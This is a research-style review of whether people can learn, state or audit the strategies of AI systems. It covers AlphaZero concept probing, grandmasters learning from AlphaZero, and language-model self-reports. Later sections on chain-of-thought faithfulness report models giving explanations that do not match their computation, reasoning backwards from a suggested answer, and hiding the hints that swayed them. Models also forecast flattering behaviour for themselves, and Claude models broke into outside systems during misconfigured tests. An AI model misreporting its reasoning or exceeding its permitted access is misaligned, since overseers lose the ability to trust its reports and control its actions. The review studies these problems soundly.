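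The Sokoban result is encouraging for people who want rules stated before anyone relies on them, because researchers described enough of the network's method to make it work on a board with sixteen times the area. But a full statement of Llama's arithmetic would list thousands of overlapping rules and be no more use to an auditor than Thompson's table was to the chess masters. An auditor who knew only that Leela's network looks ahead would expect it to play a checkmate it had already found. She would also need to know that the network's tendency toward cautious moves can override the checkmate.

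## Whether people can learn a machine's superhuman strategies

People might still learn a network's strategy by studying what the network does, even if they can't get the strategy in words. How well this works should depend partly on how similarly the network and people represent a problem. AlphaZero is a good test because it learned chess by self-play and never saw a human game, so any human ideas in its network must have developed independently.

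### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, turned human chess ideas into small programs that take a position and return a number. One returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many came from Stockfish, which scores such things as material (the total worth of the pieces), mobility, threats and the safety of the king. The researchers trained a probe for each concept at every layer of the network and at many points in training, then measured its accuracy on new positions. For concepts with a range of values, they used this score:

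r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² ÷ Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the concept's true value in a position, ĉ is the probe's reading and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0.

For the first 16,000 of a million training steps, the probes could predict very little of Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. By 64,000 steps, they scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer. Many other concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps. The researchers also tried to use these concepts to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of who would win. Material became useful for this at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000.

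Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who took part in the study, compared games between versions from different stages before he saw any of these measurements. He noticed that the version from 16,000 steps lost by misjudging the value of pieces, and the version from 32,000 steps lost by misjudging attacks on the king.

AlphaZero developed its chess openings differently from people. Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 begin with the king's pawn moving two squares, and players adopted other first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero started with every first move about equally likely and gradually dropped most of them.

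The probes failed on some concepts, especially ones about pawns, perhaps because the researchers had forced each probe to use only a few units. Because probes can detect only concepts that people think to look for, the researchers also broke the network's activity into 720 recurring patterns without human labels. They could interpret some, such as one showing how many enemy pieces can move to each square, but not most of those in the later layers. They also did not change the network's activity to test whether it used the concepts they had found.

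### Concepts that fade in later layers

Probes for threats and for differences in material did much worse in the later layers of AlphaZero's network than in the early ones. In 2025, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found the same pattern more widely in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without searching. It had learned from a conventional engine's judgements, not from reward. They probed four of its 18 layers for six concepts, such as control of the centre and knights on secure advanced squares. The best probes were up to about 85% accurate in early layers, but accuracy in layer 15 was typically 50% to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

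They also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 positions from strong players' games. According to the paper's summary, accuracy fell by 10% to 20%, but the detailed results show falls of 1 to 12 percentage points for probes trained on ordinary chess.

Lomasov and colleagues concluded that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. The network's drop to nearly amateur level at Chess960 supports the first conclusion. The probe results are weaker evidence, because a probe trained on ordinary positions may have learned cues that don't carry over. A late layer that only has to rank moves may also no longer need a separate record of where the knights are secure. Still, if a network has learned concepts that people lack, the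 late layers are a reasonable place to look for them.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked there for chess ideas that AlphaZero could teach to grandmasters. They published a revised account as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Their method had five steps:

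1. **Find positions that depend on late learning.** AlphaZero played 1,308 games. The researchers kept 3,974 positions in which the finished program and a slightly weaker version from earlier in training preferred different moves.
2. **Find a concept vector.** AlphaZero's search chooses one line of play and rejects others. The researchers recorded the network's activity at each move t of the chosen line (z⁺ₜ) and of a clearly worse line (z⁻ₜ). They then looked for a list of weights, v, that favours the chosen line throughout:

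   minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

3. **Keep concepts that another program can learn.** The researchers collected other positions in which the same weights favoured AlphaZero's chosen line. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of these, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
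4. **Keep concepts that are missing from human games.** They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and as many from human games, and extracted the basic patterns of activity in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from equal numbers of patterns from the two sets. A concept survived only if AlphaZero's patterns always did better. This removed 27.1% of what was left.
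5. **Choose example positions.** They discarded positions with known solutions and those where AlphaZero's assessment was unreliable. The rest became puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the answer.

In step 2, the dot means multiplying each unit's activity by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose three units have activities of 4, 1 and 2 in the chosen line and 1, 1 and 3 in the rejected one. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 give totals of 4 and 1, so the first unit alone separates the lines. Keeping the weights small makes most of them zero, which ties the concept to a few units. Finding the weights is a convex optimisation problem, so a solver can't get stuck on an answer that beats nearby ones but isn't the best overall. Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy the inequality as printed, so a working version has to require a gap between the two totals.

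Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass step 3, and 17 of those would also pass step 4. The concepts that pass both are new in a limited sense, because step 4 compares samples of games as AlphaZero's network represents them. A concept could pass even if grandmasters understand it but seldom get to use it.

### Four grandmasters

The players were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked at home on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. The researchers asked them to spend two hours choosing moves, then one hour studying AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, then two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts. The lines came without explanations, and nobody told the players which puzzles belonged together. Each player saw 36 or 48 puzzles in all, counting repeats. A right move with wrong reasoning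 counted as a mistake.

| Player | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The 2025 article lists only 15 final puzzles for the fourth player, which would make that player's final score 47%. Of the 13 concepts, players improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

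In one puzzle, White has to bring out a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, which invites Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then goes back to e3, giving White the position the grandmaster wanted, except that Black has made an extra pawn move.

The pawn move weakens the shelter around Black's king, even though it appears to help Black. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Beginners learn to avoid this trade, because a queen is worth about nine points and the other two pieces about six together. White comes out better with the pawn on h6 but would be lost without that pawn move. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". The grandmaster's score on new puzzles for this concept rose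 from zero to two out of four.

### How much the players learned

The scores are encouraging, but there were only four players and no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledged that studying AlphaZero's lines might simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they thought this less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. Without a comparison group that studied AlphaZero's lines in randomly chosen positions, we can't tell whether the grandmasters learned the chosen concepts or something more general about how AlphaZero plays. The researchers did make that comparison when they taught the concepts to a program, and training on random positions helped it much less. Kramnik had worked on the earlier study, so at least one player already knew AlphaZero's play well.

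The published statistics make the result look firmer than it is. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a stated standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of 0.12. But if eight concepts improved, three stayed level and two got worse, the standard error must be at least about 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the stated figure.

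Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of good chess. In one puzzle, AlphaZero chose a move that forced a draw. The grandmaster objected that other moves also kept the draw safe but gave a human opponent chances to go wrong, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". AlphaZero had trained against an equally strong opponent, so its training did not favor difficult draws over easy ones. But the marking may have missed some learning, since players in the final test often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

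### A rule or a knack

The players probably didn't learn a rule that they could state. Even the researchers had trouble describing the concepts. They summed up the one in the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to reach longer-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description fits a lot of good chess, and nobody could work out a move from it. They also compared the new concepts with ones that have human names, and found that this one was related to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. But their method linked 29% of all possible pairs of concepts, so a link is weak evidence of what a concept is.

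The grandmasters could explain particular moves. One wrote that a quiet queen move stopped a knight from advancing and protected a pawn. If they also learned what such moves had in common, they learned it tacitly, as Reber's volunteers may have learned his grammar. But like the volunteers, they may have learned only a fragment, such as the hint to consider odd-looking quiet moves. That hint is easy to put into words, but it isn't one of the 13 concepts.

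The study therefore comes close to Michie's ultra-strong standard without clearly meeting it. The players did better after the machine's lessons, but the lessons consisted of examples, and nobody tested whether other examples would have worked as well. AlphaZero's network can't explain its ideas, and the players who learned them may be able to explain only some of their uses. That partial understanding would still be useful to a chess player. An auditor could question the players about a particular move, but couldn't get a description of AlphaZero's strategy from them.

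### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from far more people. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move against Lee Sedol. In 2017, a similar program became available to the public, and human moves began to match that program's much more often, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022).

Players also got better. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, summarises research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of Go players' decisions hardly changed until a free program came out in early 2017. It then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with the largest gains among younger players. The paper also describes a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues, in which Go players with access to the program improved significantly, while those in the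 Korean army, who had no access, did not. This experiment is better evidence of cause than the grandmaster study because it includes players without access.

It's less clear what the players learned. They could have memorised good opening moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues found that players also made more new moves, and that novelty was associated with better decisions. This might mean that players were developing their own ideas, though a move copied from a program can also count as new when a person first plays it.

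Whatever human players learned was only a small part of what the programs can do. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest rating any human player has reached at no more than 3,900, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. If the two ratings were on exactly the same scale, the human could expect to win about one game in 1,600.

People did learn one Go strategy from a machine in a form they could state, the attack on rings of stones that defeated KataGo. It can be explained in a sentence or two, which may be why it was so much easier to learn than AlphaZero's chess concepts.

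### A strategy that people could pass on

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested this kind of learning outside board games. Their 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network, and each link they followed raised or lowered their score. Participants who avoided every loss could earn at most 200 points a move, or 2,000 in all, while those who accepted three losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 and score up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

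A small neural network learned to accept the losses after about five minutes of reinforcement learning, but people hardly ever discovered this strategy. The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players, and put three trained networks into the first generation of half the groups. Players in later generations chose someone from the previous generation to learn from. They saw the candidates' scores but not which of them were machines, then watched and copied the chosen player's moves. Every puzzle was new, so remembering a particular route didn't help.

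One of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the strategy. People learned it in all 15 groups that started with machines, and in nine of those groups it survived in every later generation. Each player also wrote down their approach to the task, though the next generation never saw these notes. In the groups with machines, about 30% to 50% of people in each later generation described the strategy of accepting losses. Maxime Derex, who worked on this study, had also run the wheel experiment, in which students' wheels got faster without anyone understanding them better. In this study, many people could say what they had learned.

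Unlike the grandmaster study, this experiment had a proper comparison group. But the researchers had designed the task so that the best strategy was hard to discover and easy to copy. In their pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help but couldn't learn or pass on those that needed long, exact sequences of actions.

Brinkmann and colleagues also discuss AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It does this better than people do, but its discoveries haven't yet given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold. Scientists can use its predictions without learning to make similar ones themselves.

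## Whether a system can state its own rules

AlphaZero and AlphaFold can't describe how they work, because they produce only moves and protein shapes. A language model will answer when asked how it works, usually fluently, and researchers can sometimes check its answer against what happens inside the network.

Arithmetic provides the clearest case. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Two paths through the network work on the sum at the same time:

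- One path uses approximate values. From a number in the high thirties and another near 60, it gets a total somewhere in the nineties.
- The other path ignores the size of the numbers and works out the last digit. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favours answers ending in 5.

Suppose the estimate narrows the answer to the ten numbers from 88 to 97. Only 95 ends in 5, so the two paths together give the exact answer. A rough estimate is enough because any ten consecutive numbers include just one with a given last digit.

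When a user asks how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude describes the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. That method is correct, but the researchers found that the network uses a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" without such guidance, and nothing in its training made its explanations match its calculations.

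A user would have no reason to doubt the explanation, since both methods give 95. Even a wrong answer might not reveal that the explanation is false, because a network whose estimate was ten too low would answer 85, the same as a child who forgot to carry the 1.

### Putting a simple rule into words

Self-descriptions are easier to score when researchers choose the rule. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, built a test called ArticulateRules from 29 kinds of simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". A model reads lists of five words labelled true or false, labels some new lists, and then states the rule. The researchers also altered some lists, for example by misspelling a word or replacing "cat" with "gato", to find out which rule a model was applying.

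Most of this work was finished by June 2023, so the models are old. Each model had to state the three kinds of rule that it applied best. GPT-4 got 72% of its statements right and GPT-3 got 7%. When the models only had to choose between two statements, GPT-4 was always right and GPT-3 did no better than guessing.

The researchers then trained GPT-3 further until it applied ten kinds of rule with more than 90% accuracy, even to altered lists, but it stated none of 200 rules correctly. After more training on examples of correct explanations, it still scored zero on seven of the ten kinds and above 15% on only one.

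GPT-4's success is harder to interpret. The labelled examples were still available to it, so it could have worked out the rule by reading them, just as an onlooker could. Sherburn and colleagues also pointed out that a perfect score doesn't prove a model is using the expected rule. It might be looking for either "lizard" or the invented word "zyrpluk", and nobody would find out because no test includes "zyrpluk".

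### Describing behaviour learned in training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on many examples of a behaviour without ever describing it, then asked about it in a new conversation that contained no examples. Some models had learned to prefer a gamble on a large reward to a smaller but certain one. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained this way described its attitude to lotteries as "Risk-seeking". Another had learned to write programs with security flaws, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) quotes its answer: "The code I write is insecure".

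*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated these tests on open models with 9 to 32 billion weights. The gambling model described itself correctly every time, and the model that wrote insecure code did so 85% of the time. In a harder test, a model learned to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a secret word. Its answers about the word were right 66% of the time when the word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

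The researchers had trained only a tiny addition to one layer of each network. When they replaced it with a single list of numbers added to the layer's activity, the descriptions remained about as accurate. This suggests that training may push a model's activity in a direction that represents risk, affecting both the gambles it chooses and the words it uses about itself. The description would then be true because it has the same cause as the behaviour, and the model wouldn't need to examine itself.

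A constant push of this kind can't easily explain a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) mentions evidence that self-descriptions get worse when a behaviour depends on a trigger.

A single word like "risk-seeking" also leaves out most of what someone would want to know about how a model decides. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, therefore asked for numbers. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. Each character gave five features random weights between −100 and 100 and chose the option with the higher total:

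total = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

Here ω is the weight of a feature and o is how much of it the option has. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, and he is choosing between two flats whose other features are equal. The first flat scores 0.9 for height and 0.5 for area, so it gets 72 − 20 = 52. The second scores 0.4 and 0.1 and gets 32 − 4 = 28, so he takes the first.

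Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, learned from 50 choices by each character but never saw the weights behind those choices. The models then made new choices, which the researchers used to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. In separate conversations, the models reported their own weights, and these reports correlated with the estimates at 0.54 and 0.50. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what buyers want can't explain the result.

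The researchers next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Both are close to the 0.80 that Morris's group found when people described how they had chosen homes, although the two studies calculated their figures differently. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't given them.

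### Training a model to explain itself

It is harder to check a model's reports about its internal activity, because somebody has to know the right answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, got their answers from interpretability methods and used them to train models on three kinds of question:

- What sort of text makes a particular internal feature active?
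- How would the output change if researchers replaced some of the internal activity with activity from another sentence?
- Would the answer to a multiple-choice question change if someone removed a hint from it?

For the last two, they compared three models' explanations of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The table shows how often each model's explanations were completely right.

| Model giving the explanation | Replacing internal activity | Removing a hint |
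|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The hint changed the model's answer to about half of the questions, but before training the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. After training, the model explained its own behavior much better than Llama could.

The results for the first question suggest that this advantage comes from similarity. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 when describing its own features, but the older Llama-3-8B scored 77 on the same features. A related model with 70 billion weights scored between 64 and 74, depending on how the researchers connected the two networks. An explainer seems to need internal activity similar to that of the model it explains, which a close relative can also have. The training answers also came from interpretability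 methods that make mistakes, and a model could learn to reproduce those mistakes.

Training a model to explain itself raises another problem, because the training may change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether the explanations keep up. They trained models to minimise this quantity:

error in explanations + λ × change in behaviour

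The explanations in the training data always described the original model. With λ set to 1, the model's behaviour still changed a little. In cases where its old and new behaviour called for different explanations, its explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for judging whether people in Reddit posts had behaved badly, and 63% for refusing requests. With λ set to 0, behaviour changed more and the explanations fitted the original model better.

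For the questions with hints, Guo and colleagues also copied network activity from one question to another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects tended to be large in the same places in the network, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with about 0.53 when λ was 0. This is good evidence that the explanation depends on much of the same activity as the answer. However, the explanations were very limited, covering only whether one named part of the input had made a difference.

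### Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself, but other people have to infer it from your face or behaviour. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the hunger example to explain that a language model would have privileged access only if its reports drew on something an observer can't get from its inputs and outputs.

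A system that seems to report on its own workings may be relying on text that anyone could read. One model seemed able to report its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, but later work found that its reports followed the style of the text it had just written.

*Looking Inward* (2024) gave the debate its present form. It reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained on the same data. More recently, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanations help someone else predict what it will do. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for another patient who differs in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers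 scored the benefit like this:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from another family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family of models. They take this small drop as evidence for privileged access. It also means that another capable model could have supplied about nine-tenths of the benefit.

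Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five models making predictions got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found no sign of privileged access when models had to forecast their behaviour. They measured how often models did such things as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and how the rate varied from one situation to another. Then they asked each model to predict its own rates. The results for models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were:

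| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation with its real behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its forecast from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its forecast after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its forecast for "capable AI agents in general" after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

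The models' forecasts seem to come from general ideas about how AI assistants behave, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people's accounts of themselves come from common beliefs. Asking a model about itself mainly added a bias in its own favour. Its forecasts of its own harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower than its forecasts for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3, for example, wrongly predicted that it would never give in to a user's objections on any subject.

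The two studies can both be right. Mayne's models explained an answer to a particular case, and the test was whether the same considerations decided a very similar case. Blandfort and Pawar asked for forecasts across whole classes of situation. But Mayne's comparison left out explanations from models in the same family, so it can't show whether a closely related model would have done as well. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that similarity between models accounted for most of the apparent advantage in an earlier test of their judgements about language.

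Another kind of test changes the network's internal activity in a way that the input doesn't reveal. Researchers at Anthropic added a pattern of activity for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and asked Claude whether it noticed anything unusual. It detected the change about 20% of the time and never reported one when there was none. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspected in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models might notice only that something was odd. They couldn't test the Claude model Anthropic had used, so they tested four open models. They also added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any direct change to its internal activity. The models often mistook this for interference with their activity, even after the researchers had explained the difference.

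Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models predict labels calculated from their own activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. When the researchers made the labels independent of the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would have reached by always choosing the more common label.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. The access researchers have found is slight or depends on special training, and a model's fluency doesn't indicate whether it has any.

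### Why reward doesn't make reasoning readable

A model writes its chain of thought before answering and can use it to work out the answer, so a chain of thought might seem more trustworthy than an explanation. But if training rewards only the final answer, two chains of thought that both end in 95 get the same reward, even if one is a clear argument and the other jumps between languages and leaves out the decisive step. The reward favours readable text only if readability helps the model get more answers right. Pre-training on human writing gives the model a readable style to begin with, but rewarding only the answer puts no direct pressure on the model to keep that style.

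*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first giving it examples of reasoning to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the model got rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right place. Its score on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). However, its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages within one response.

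To train the finished model, R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the company as saying this reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance". R1's other training more than made up for the loss, and it scored 79.8% on the competition, higher than R1-Zero.

Making a model's chain of thought faithful is harder than keeping it in English, since a language reward can't detect whether the chain leaves out what decided the answer. Anthropic found both faithful and unfaithful reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was finding the root, and the researchers found features for the square root of 64. When another problem required the cosine of 23,423, the model claimed to have calculated it, but the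 researchers found no sign of a calculation, although their methods could have missed one. The last step of that problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. When the researchers told the model that the final answer was 4, it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the start of the cosine's value.

### Hints that models mention and steps that they need

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model changes its answer to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *TRACE* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used less than half the time.

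Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, found a higher rate of acknowledgement in 12 open models. In the 10,506 cases where the models followed misleading hints, they acknowledged the hint somewhere 88.2% of the time, but in more than half of the cases the final answer didn't mention it. Models varied a great deal. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged hints in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its answers. That study counted keywords, so its figures are approximate. Someone who reads only the answer could easily miss an influence that the chain of thought mentions.

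Hint tests can make a chain of thought look more or less faithful than it is. A chain might mention a hint and include a claim that it was ignored, even though the model's answer was based on it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can also be faithful without mentioning the hint. A chain that leaves out one influence may still describe other steps that helped produce the answer, just as a doctor's notes can give the real grounds for a diagnosis without recording that a colleague suggested it first.

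Researchers can also remove or change parts of the chain and see whether the answer changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts early experiments in which answers often stayed the same despite errors in the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found large differences between kinds of model. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the written steps were necessary for the answer. In o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason by reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, and almost no single step was enough on its own. On the sixth task, a set of medical questions, 24% were necessary.

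Rewarding correct answers may train a model to depend on what it writes, but the reward doesn't require the text to make sense to people. An unnecessary step isn't always a fault, because a model that has already reached the answer can still write out a sound argument for the reader's benefit. That argument isn't evidence of how the model got the answer.

A step in a model's reasoning can affect its answer without meaning what a reader thinks it means. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes how important a step looks to a judge from how much it contributes to the answer. Words such as "wait" make a model appear to be reconsidering, and readers may take the text as a record of its real reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about what legibility is. Some ask whether a person can follow the text, while others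 ask whether a weaker model can use it to catch a bad answer. A chain of reasoning may read smoothly and still skip a step that only a strong model could fill in. As models improve, their reasoning could therefore become harder for people to use without looking any less clear.

### When to rely on a self-description

A self-description that is often wrong can still be useful if it is easy to check. If a model's explanation for rejecting a loan cites the applicant's income, a tester can change the income and see whether the decision changes. The tester should also change details that the explanation left out, such as the applicant's sex, because that is how researchers exposed GPT-5.2's reason for going straight on. This approach wouldn't expose Claude's account of carrying the 1, because both methods of addition give the same answers. Only evidence from inside the network could tell them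 apart.

Models' untrained reports are unreliable, but developers can improve some of them through training. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small addition to a model that helps it report behaviours it has learned. Such training works best where researchers already know enough correct answers to train and test the reports. Qwen3-8B's 83% score on hints is a reason to trust its answers to similar questions about hints, but it gives little reason to trust the model's account of how it diagnoses a disease.

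Self-descriptions are least reliable as assurances that a model won't do something harmful. Models are biased toward flattering self-descriptions, so they are likely to give such assurances whether or not they are true, and they may not mention a behaviour that depends on a trigger. An admission deserves more attention, because although a model that reports writing insecure code could be wrong, its report gives someone a reason to read the code.

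## Whether a strategy can be audited without being understood

An organisation may have to decide whether to use a system before anyone can describe the rules the system follows. It can still test the system, look for contradictions in its judgements, check its output and ask people to search it for hidden faults. These checks take time, and people were already arguing in 1960 about whether there would be enough.

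### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, accepted that people could perhaps understand any machine they built, sooner or later. The trouble was that "later" might mean after the machine had finished its task, or even generations afterwards. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that learns can develop strategies its designer did not foresee.
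2. It can also act faster than people can follow.
3. To prevent a disaster, people need a way to stop the machine and enough information to know when to stop it. Wiener compared a lack of information to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles falls over because he can't sense the position of his own body.
4. People may therefore have a working off switch and still use it too late.

Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

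Wiener's evidence that machines could outgrow their makers came from draughts programs like the one Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine has no will, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" apart from the occasional malfunction, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field no threat to man, and Samuel (1981) still described Wiener's later concern as "almost paranoid" and largely unjustified, because computers had done so much good. But few computers in use by 1981 learned from experience, so their good record was little evidence against what Wiener had said about machines that do.

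Samuel was right that a programmer writes the rule by which a program learns. But as Turing had pointed out, people can know a rule without knowing everything that follows from it, so Samuel's premise does not refute Wiener's conclusion.

Later events support Wiener's first premise, since nobody at DeepMind foresaw AlphaZero's strategies. They also support his worry about delay. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. The company did not discover one of the cases, which happened in January 2026, until August.

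Wiener's argument is weaker where people can spend months testing a machine before they rely on it. But Wiener also saw that nobody could train a machine to fight a nuclear war using real ones, so its makers would have to use a war game. If the game's scoring didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival.

### What a clean test record establishes

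Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic program on 10,000 independent cases and finds no failures. If the program's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty is given by:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10000) ≈ 0.0003

The hospital can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no more than about 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses. The true number might be zero, but the tests can't rule out 300. When no trial fails, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

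A low limit requires many trials. To get the limit down to one failure per million uses, the hospital would need three million trials without a failure. To keep the chance of any failure in a million uses to at most about 5%, it would need about 60 million. But the calculation requires no knowledge of how the program works, so it applies equally to a neural network, a look-up table or a doctor.

The limit holds only if the trials are independent. If the hospital had run 100 cases 100 times each, and the program always gave the same answer to the same case, the hospital would have only 100 independent results. The limit would then be about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses.

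The test cases must also resemble those the program will meet in use. A program might miss a rare infection in one out of five patients who have it. If one test patient in 100,000 has the infection, the expected number of failures in 10,000 trials is 0.02, so the program has about a 98% chance of finishing the test without a failure. If an outbreak then raises the rate to one patient in 100, about 10,000 of the next million patients will have the infection and the program will miss about 2,000 of them, far more than the supposed limit of 300.

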